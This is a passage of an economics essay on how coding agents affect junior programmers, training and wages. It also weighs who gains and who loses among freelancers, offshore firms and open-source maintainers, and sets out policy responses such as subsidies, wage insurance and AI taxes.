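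The retreat's claim that juniors have become more profitable can be true without giving companies a reason to hire them. At the bookkeeping firm, a junior who directs an agent completes a small task for $143, which saves $337 compared with a senior working by hand. Before agents, a junior saved only $60. But a senior who directs the agent saves $387, and a company deciding whether to hire a junior compares the junior with that option rather than with earlier juniors.

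The option also has an unusual weakness, because the junior can leave before the company benefits. The retreat took place under the Chatham House rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether the participants' companies hired more juniors.

Participants at the retreat were more concerned about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals. If they are right, the shortage could arrive sooner than in the example above, because these engineers should become seniors over the next six years. They discussed apprenticeships and rotating people between teams, but acknowledged that no organization had solved the problem.

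The head of IBM's Danish business said in November 2026 that the company, which plans to triple its entry-level hiring, was profiting from competitors' slowness to hire young IT specialists, according to Computerworld's *IBM "er gået fuldstændig mod strømmen," siger direktør Thomas Kovsted* (2026). The strategy makes sense because a company that keeps hiring while others stop can choose among better graduates. But these statements come from IBM's own managers, and hiring can triple and still be below its earlier level. A company that cut its intake from 300 to 60 and then tripled it would still hire 40% fewer juniors than before.

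Staffing records are better evidence than announcements, but the records are mixed. The number of juniors grew at Anthropic, but Copilot probably led large companies to hire fewer. To judge a program like IBM's, outsiders would need to know how many juniors the company hired before and after the announcement, what work they do, and how many eventually become seniors.

### Who would still choose the career

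Even if companies later want more juniors, fewer people may want to become programmers. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models young people who choose between a career that starts with junior work and one that needs no experience. In the model, automating junior work lowers starting pay and raises senior pay. Because people care about when they earn as well as how much, some choose the career that needs no experience.

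Suppose, for illustration, that juniors earn 40 and seniors earn 60, and that the two career stages are twenty years apart. A machine then does junior work for 30, so junior pay falls to 30. In the model, cheaper junior work makes seniors more productive, which raises their pay to about 73. Total pay rises from 100 to 103, but at an interest rate of 3% a year, the career is worth 4% less to someone starting out. If the machine did the work for 10 instead, senior pay would rise to about 151, and the career would be worth 28% more than it was before the machine.

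In Asriyan and colleagues' model, automation does the most harm when it is only slightly cheaper than juniors, because it discourages beginners without producing much. It then lowers the economy's long-run output, even though markets work perfectly. They also found that US industries in which robots and software mainly threatened junior work later lost more jobs than industries in which senior work was more exposed. This supports the mechanism, but those technologies are older than coding agents. Agents also seem far cheaper than juniors for small tasks. That would put programming closer to the case in which automation makes the career more attractive, provided beginners can still find a first job.

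Enrolment in computing degrees should be one of the earliest signs that people are turning away from programming, because it changes about four years before the number of juniors does and about ten years before the number of seniors. But a fall in enrolment doesn't necessarily reduce the number of juniors. If 60,000 people graduate and companies hire only 30,000 of them, enrolment could fall by a quarter and companies could still fill every junior job. The shortage would appear when companies wanted to hire 50,000 again. Students may also be reacting to a few years of bad job prospects that will be over by the time they graduate.

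### Paying for training when routine work no longer does

**Subsidies.** Singapore's SkillsFuture program refunds up to 90% of wage costs when companies provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. At the bookkeeping firm, a 90% refund would cut the cost of a task done by hand by a junior from $420 to $150. The agent would still be cheaper at $93, because $120 of the junior's cost is the senior's time. If the junior directs an agent, the same refund brings the cost down to $98, close to the agent's $93. A subsidy for mentors' time would therefore address the problem more directly than one that covers only juniors' wages.

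Subsidies also pay for training that would have happened anyway. In the national example, 60% of the money for refunding all 50,000 juniors would go to the 30,000 whom companies were already going to hire. Paying only for additional juniors would be cheaper, but companies could qualify by first cutting their normal hiring.

**Assigned mentors.** Russinovich and Hanselman propose one mentor for every three to five juniors, which looks manageable for the profession as a whole. If juniors in the national example leave at a steady rate, about 270,000 are in training at any time. With four juniors per mentor and one day of mentoring a week, training them would take about 1.4% of all senior working time. But a single company still pays for the mentor and may lose the junior. Ide's model also suggests that the choice of mentors matters, because a program that assigns juniors to whoever is least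 busy could preserve the number of jobs and still pass on weaker skills.

**Paid apprenticeships with a commitment to stay.** Juniors could agree to stay at the company for some years after their training, at lower pay. This would repay the company, but Kellogg Insight points out that it would be costly for the apprentice. It could also trap people in bad jobs. If a new employer could buy out the rest of the agreement, that risk would be smaller and the first company would still be repaid. Competing companies could instead share the cost of training through an industry fund, though companies outside the fund could hire the trained programmers without contributing.

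**Changed degrees.** Universities could teach students enough to make them more useful than an agent from their first day at work. Rayo recommends teaching general principles that apply to many kinds of work, and Garicano adds practice in diagnosing AI models' mistakes and deep knowledge of a particular industry. This would spare companies the most expensive part of training, but it would be hard to do. Universities mostly teach knowledge that has been written down, which agents already have, and an agent released in a student's final year may be much better than the one the degree was designed around. Long placements in companies could teach more of what students can learn only from experience, but companies would again need a reason to offer them.

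Ide lists taxes or limits on automation as possible responses if evidence shows that a particular tool does enough damage to training. They would be hard to target in programming because the same agent can take work from one junior and help another learn. They would also mean giving up immediate gains to prevent a loss that may be decades away.

Keeping seniors in the profession longer would help sooner than any change to training. If 3% of seniors left each year instead of 4%, the shortfall in the example after ten years would be about 5% instead of 13%. Shorter training would only modestly raise the number of new seniors each year. If juniors became seniors in four years instead of six, and left at the same yearly rate until then, about 86% would qualify instead of 80%. A yearly intake of 30,000 would then produce just under 26,000 new seniors a year instead of 24,000, plus a one-time gain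 from those who qualified early.

The case for government action depends partly on why training declines. In Ide's model, companies ignore some of the value of the knowledge they pass on, so a well-designed subsidy could raise total welfare. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, everyone takes that value fully into account, and any policy that prevents the long-run loss makes some workers worse off. Today's seniors would be most likely to lose, because they learned while junior work still paid for training and, without the policy, would earn more as their skills became scarce.

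## Who gains and who pays

Coding agents save money when they make software cheaper to produce, but software users don't automatically get the savings. Companies can lower their prices, keep the money as profit or pay their programmers more, and competition largely decides which they do. Each group involved could gain or lose:

| Group | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| People and firms that use software | Lower prices, programs they couldn't afford before | Security flaws, reliance on abandoned code |
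| Firms that sell software | Lower costs | Cheaper rivals, customers who build their own |
| AI vendors | Fees from companies that use agents | Price wars, the cost of computing |
| Senior programmers | Higher pay for judgment | Less bargaining power as agents improve |
| Juniors and would-be entrants | Cheaper ways to learn or start a business | A first job and the experience it brings |
| Freelancers | Faster work, new AI projects | Small jobs, the advantage of a good reputation |
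| Offshore service firms | Fewer hours of work per project | Fewer hours to bill |
| Open-source maintainers | Cheaper development | Visitors who become paying customers |

### Lower prices, profits or pay

With custom software, programmers' time is part of the cost of every sale. In a standard economic model, *n* equal companies each choose how much to sell, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. When the cost of a program falls, the companies pass on

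*n* / (*n* + 1)

of the saving. A company without rivals passes on half, two companies pass on two thirds and ten pass on 91%.

Packaged software works differently because a company pays to write it once, however many copies it sells. If customers can't easily switch, the company's most profitable price doesn't depend on what the program cost to write, so cheaper programming gives it no reason to charge less. Those customers gain if the company spends the savings on a better product, or if cheaper programming brings in new rivals. But few people want to move ten years of accounts to another bookkeeping package, so a new rival may have to be much cheaper to win them over.

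Programmers get part of the savings from coding agents if other companies want to hire them. A senior programmer with three job offers can ask for a raise, but a graduate has no such bargaining power if an agent could do the same work for $3.

AI vendors seem to receive only a small part of the savings on each task. In the invented bookkeeping firm example, giving an agent a task a senior used to do by hand saves $387, and the vendor's fee is about $3. But total spending can be large. Copilot cost individuals $10 a month when it went on sale in 2022, while the firm that doubled its pull requests was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026, equal to 7.6% of a typical US developer's salary. Vendors keep only some of this as profit because they must pay for chips and electricity.

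### Programmers' pay since 2022

Official wage figures allow a comparison of low-paid and high-paid developers. The May 2022 survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics was the last before ChatGPT's release.

| Developers' yearly pay | May 2022 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $71,280 | $79,850 | $82,460 | +15.7% |
| Median | $127,260 | $133,080 | $135,980 | +6.9% |
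| 90th percentile | $198,100 | $211,450 | $214,670 | +8.4% |

Consumer prices rose about 10% over those three years, so the median and the 90th percentile lost some buying power, while the 10th percentile gained about 5%.

The faster growth at the 10th percentile does not necessarily contradict the claim that experts gain at beginners' expense, because the 10th percentile, like average pay, also rises when companies hire fewer low-paid people. A rough calculation suggests that if every developer had received the same percentage raise and the lowest-paid 5% of jobs had disappeared, the 10th percentile would have outgrown the median by about this much. Low-paid developers also include experienced people in cheap regions, so the 10th percentile is only a rough guide to juniors' pay.

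The figures also contain little information about agents. The May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of surveys going back to November 2022, with older wages adjusted to May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Only the last round took place after the release of Claude Code. The survey also leaves out the self-employed and any bonuses that don't depend on output.

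Median developer pay at software publishers rose 9.7% between May 2024 and May 2025, to $164,550, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It rose only 1% to 2% in the other large industries that employ developers. Software publishers may be sharing their savings with developers, but they may also be hiring fewer juniors, and a few large employers could account for the increase.

In *The data does not show mass unemployment*, Lemire (2026) points out that the United States had more developers per head in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher. This is good evidence that the profession has not collapsed, but both figures cover only people already working as developers. The number of openings matters more to people trying to enter the profession. In August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast about 129,200 openings a year for developers and testers over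 the next decade. A year later, it forecast 106,100, or 18% fewer.

### Freelancers

Freelancers feel a fall in demand sooner than employees because clients can stop ordering. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied firms' payments through Ramp, the expense management company where Stevens works. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in spring 2022 spent nothing there three years later. The firms that had relied on freelancers most spent about three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more. If AI did the same work, clients kept most of the money that freelancers lost.

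That is probably too favorable to AI. Firms with unusually high freelance spending in one quarter tend to return to normal later, with or without AI. Stevens also couldn't see what the firms paid their own staff to run and check the AI. The freelance payments in the data cover every kind of work, not just programming.

Experience may protect freelancers less than it protects employees. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 people who were active on Upwork in 2022, up to March 2026. Contracts in the categories most exposed to AI fell by 7% relative to unexposed ones, and by almost 10% in the last year of the data. In exposed categories, a freelancer's education, work history and client ratings became weaker predictors of demand, while price became a stronger one. In the last year, freelancers with strong profiles had lost about 10% of their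 contracts relative to those with weaker profiles, after subtracting the same difference in unexposed categories.

Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of work, so they hire whoever charges less. This is plausible for small jobs with a clear result, where the client doesn't need someone who knows the company's systems. But the most exposed category is translation, so the pattern may be weaker in programming. The data also leave out freelancers who closed their accounts, so the losses could be larger.

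Studies of freelance programmers have conflicting results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one in which web developers completed more tasks and earned more in the year after ChatGPT's release, while translators did worse. Another found that posts for software and web development jobs fell 21% relative to posts for manual work. Both findings could be right if clients stopped posting simple jobs and developers moved to larger ones. A third study, summarized in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that demand in fields such as machine learning programming rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

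Upwork's results fit a move toward larger projects. In the second quarter of 2026, clients' total spending fell 3.6% from a year earlier, to $966 million, but spending per client rose 5%, to a record $5,230, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. The company said AI was automating simple jobs faster than it had expected. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that demand grew 109% in a year for skills with AI in the name and 23% for the other skills on its list. The list contains only fast-growing skills, so it can't show how freelancers did overall.

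Learning to use AI may not protect freelancers' income. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, nine of them developers. Five of the nine said AI was replacing work, and four of those five used it themselves. One student who builds websites has stopped writing about 40% of the code by hand. The first freelancer to work twice as fast can earn more, but once everyone does, clients can offer half as much per job. Nine developers are too few to show how common these experiences are.

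### Offshore service firms

Companies in India and elsewhere write and maintain software for foreign clients, often for an hourly fee. If agents cut the hours on an hourly contract by 30%, the company loses 30% of its revenue from that contract. If the price is fixed, the company keeps the savings until the contract comes up for renewal.

Agents also make cheap labor less of an advantage. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and programmers cost $100 an hour in the United States and $30 in India. Sending the job abroad saves $7,000. If agents reduce the job to 20 hours in both places, sending it abroad saves only $1,400, which may not justify the trouble of explaining the job to people in another time zone.

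There is little evidence yet that this is happening on a large scale. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce, but its chief executive blamed mismatched skills rather than AI. Agents had been in wide use for only a few months by then. Raymond and Dillon's estimates of Copilot's effect on hiring in India were too imprecise to settle the question.

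### Open-source maintainers

Most software relies on open-source packages, which anyone can use for free. Many maintainers earn money from the attention their packages get. A programmer who reads the documentation may notice a paid version or hire the maintainer as a consultant. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue that agents deprive maintainers of this attention, because an agent can choose and install a package without the user ever seeing the project's website.

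This may already have happened to Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%.

In Koren and colleagues' model, agents make packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of building new ones. But agents also reduce the maintainer's reward, because only people who use a project directly bring in money. If a share *v* of users goes through agents, the reward falls to 1 − *v* times its old level, and in the long run so does the number of packages that developers share.

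At *v* = 0.7 the reward falls by 70%, while development gets only about 12% cheaper. For as many developers to start projects as before, the reward could fall by no more than 11%, which would require agent users to bring in at least 84% as much money as direct users. With the economists' preferred values, the formulas imply that users are about 36% worse off than before agents. Each person still chooses the agent because it helps them, without considering the packages that developers will never release as a result.

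The danger is real, but the model probably exaggerates it. In the model, the number of shared packages depends on the reward per user divided by the cost of releasing and maintaining a package. Koren and colleagues hold that cost constant, but agents can write documentation and fix bugs. If agents cut the cost by 70% as well, the number of packages would stay the same. Organizations also contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through employees' time, which doesn't depend on website visits. But agents can also add to maintainers' work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated junk.

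Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. Agents already record which packages they load, so the payments would be technically feasible. But if only one company paid, it would have higher costs than its rivals, so the companies would have to agree on the system or governments would have to require it.

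### How much users gain

Economists measure users' gains as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. When a price falls, existing customers gain the whole difference. New customers gain less because the product wasn't worth the old price to them. If their valuations are spread evenly between the old and new prices, they gain half the difference on average. Free software has no price to compare, so researchers ask people how much money they would accept to go without it.

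In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in US business kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. He estimated that innovators at first earned extra profits worth about 7% of an innovation's value, but those profits shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up, while users benefited for much longer. For open-source software, Koren and colleagues put development costs at an even smaller share, about 0.1% of the value to users.

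This is a good reason to expect users to gain the most from coding agents, but Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and most of the economy. Companies may keep more of the value when only a few of them can afford to train the best models. Savings from agents also have to pass through two markets, since AI vendors sell to software companies, which sell to users. Users may receive little if either market lacks competition. If spending on AI coding overtook developers' salaries by 2028, as forecast, vendors would earn much more revenue than they do today.

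Nordhaus also measured how innovators and consumers split the gains, but not what displaced workers lose. Some workers could lose their careers even if innovators kept only 2% of the value.

### When the total rises and entrants lose

Suppose a few companies sell custom programs in a small market. Before coding agents arrive, competition keeps the price equal to the cost of labor. All the numbers are invented.

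| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs sold per year | 100 | 120 |
| Price of a program | $40,000 | $34,000 |
| Seniors | 20, earning $140,000 each | 20, earning $150,000 each |
| Juniors | 20, earning $60,000 each | 10, earning $60,000 each |
| Agent fees | None | $240,000 |
| Software companies' profit | None | $240,000 |

Ten people who would have had junior jobs now earn $40,000 each in other work. Assume that half of the agent fees are profit for the AI vendor. The yearly gains and losses are then:

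| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The 100 existing customers | +$600,000 |
| The 20 new customers | +$60,000 |
| Software companies | +$240,000 |
| Seniors | +$200,000 |
| AI vendor | +$120,000 |
| Would-be juniors | −$200,000 |
| Total | +$1,020,000 |

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change counts as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The market passes this test because the winners gain $1.22 million and could pay the ten entrants a total of $200,000 while keeping more than $1 million.

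Critics object that unpaid compensation doesn't help the losers. The test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, because everybody is then better off. Without payment, a change that leaves ten people $20,000 a year poorer can still pass the test. The test also counts a dollar equally for everyone, though $20,000 matters more to somebody earning $40,000 than to a profitable company. In this example, the losses would outweigh the gains only if a dollar lost by an entrant counted for more than six dollars gained by the winners.

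The usual defense of the test is that a society makes many such changes, and people who lose from one will gain from others. This defense works well for small losses, such as paying a little more for one product. It is less convincing when someone misses out on a career, because cheaper software won't make up for it.

The entrants' losses may also grow over time. If all ten would eventually have become senior programmers earning $150,000 a year but instead reach $70,000 in other work, together they lose $800,000 a year. Full compensation would then take about two thirds of the winners' gains. A later shortage of senior programmers would also reduce those gains.

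### Wage insurance, AI taxes and income support

Lichtenberg reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei called for government responses to AI job losses, including wage insurance and a universal basic income. When workers lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. The United States used to offer it to some workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years.

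Wage insurance could help an experienced programmer whose pay falls from $140,000 to $100,000. It encourages people to take a new job quickly, since they get the money only if they work. But it would do nothing for graduates who never got a first programming job, because they have no earlier salary to insure. A government could use the average starting salary in their field instead, but it would then also pay graduates who never wanted to become programmers.

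A tax on AI use could raise money for compensation and slow the replacement of juniors. But companies spend little on agents compared with what they save, so the rate would have to be very high. In the example, raising $200,000 from $240,000 in agent fees would require an 83% tax, even if nobody cut back on agents to avoid it. A tax of about 5% on software sales would raise the same amount. At the firms in Stevens's study that had relied most on freelancers, even a 100% tax on AI spending would raise only about three cents for each dollar freelancers lost.

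A tax on AI use would fall as heavily on someone who learns from an agent as on a company that replaces junior programmers with one. Taxing vendors' profits would avoid that problem, but if Nordhaus's average holds, those profits are a tiny part of the gains. Ordinary taxes on income, profits and spending reach more of the people who gain, including customers and well-paid senior programmers.

Income support is the only one of these remedies that reaches entrants without proof that AI kept them from getting a job. A universal basic income would do this, but paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the US economy, and most of the money would go to people whom agents haven't harmed. Unemployment benefits for people who have never worked, such as those Australia pays, would cost far less. Neither payment replaces the experience that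 juniors would have gained, so governments that want to preserve the career path would also need training subsidies.

National programs also leave out people abroad. If an American company replaces a web developer in Bangladesh with an agent, the company and its customers save money while the developer loses income. A full tally of gains and losses would include that loss, but no American wage insurance or basic income would compensate the developer for it.
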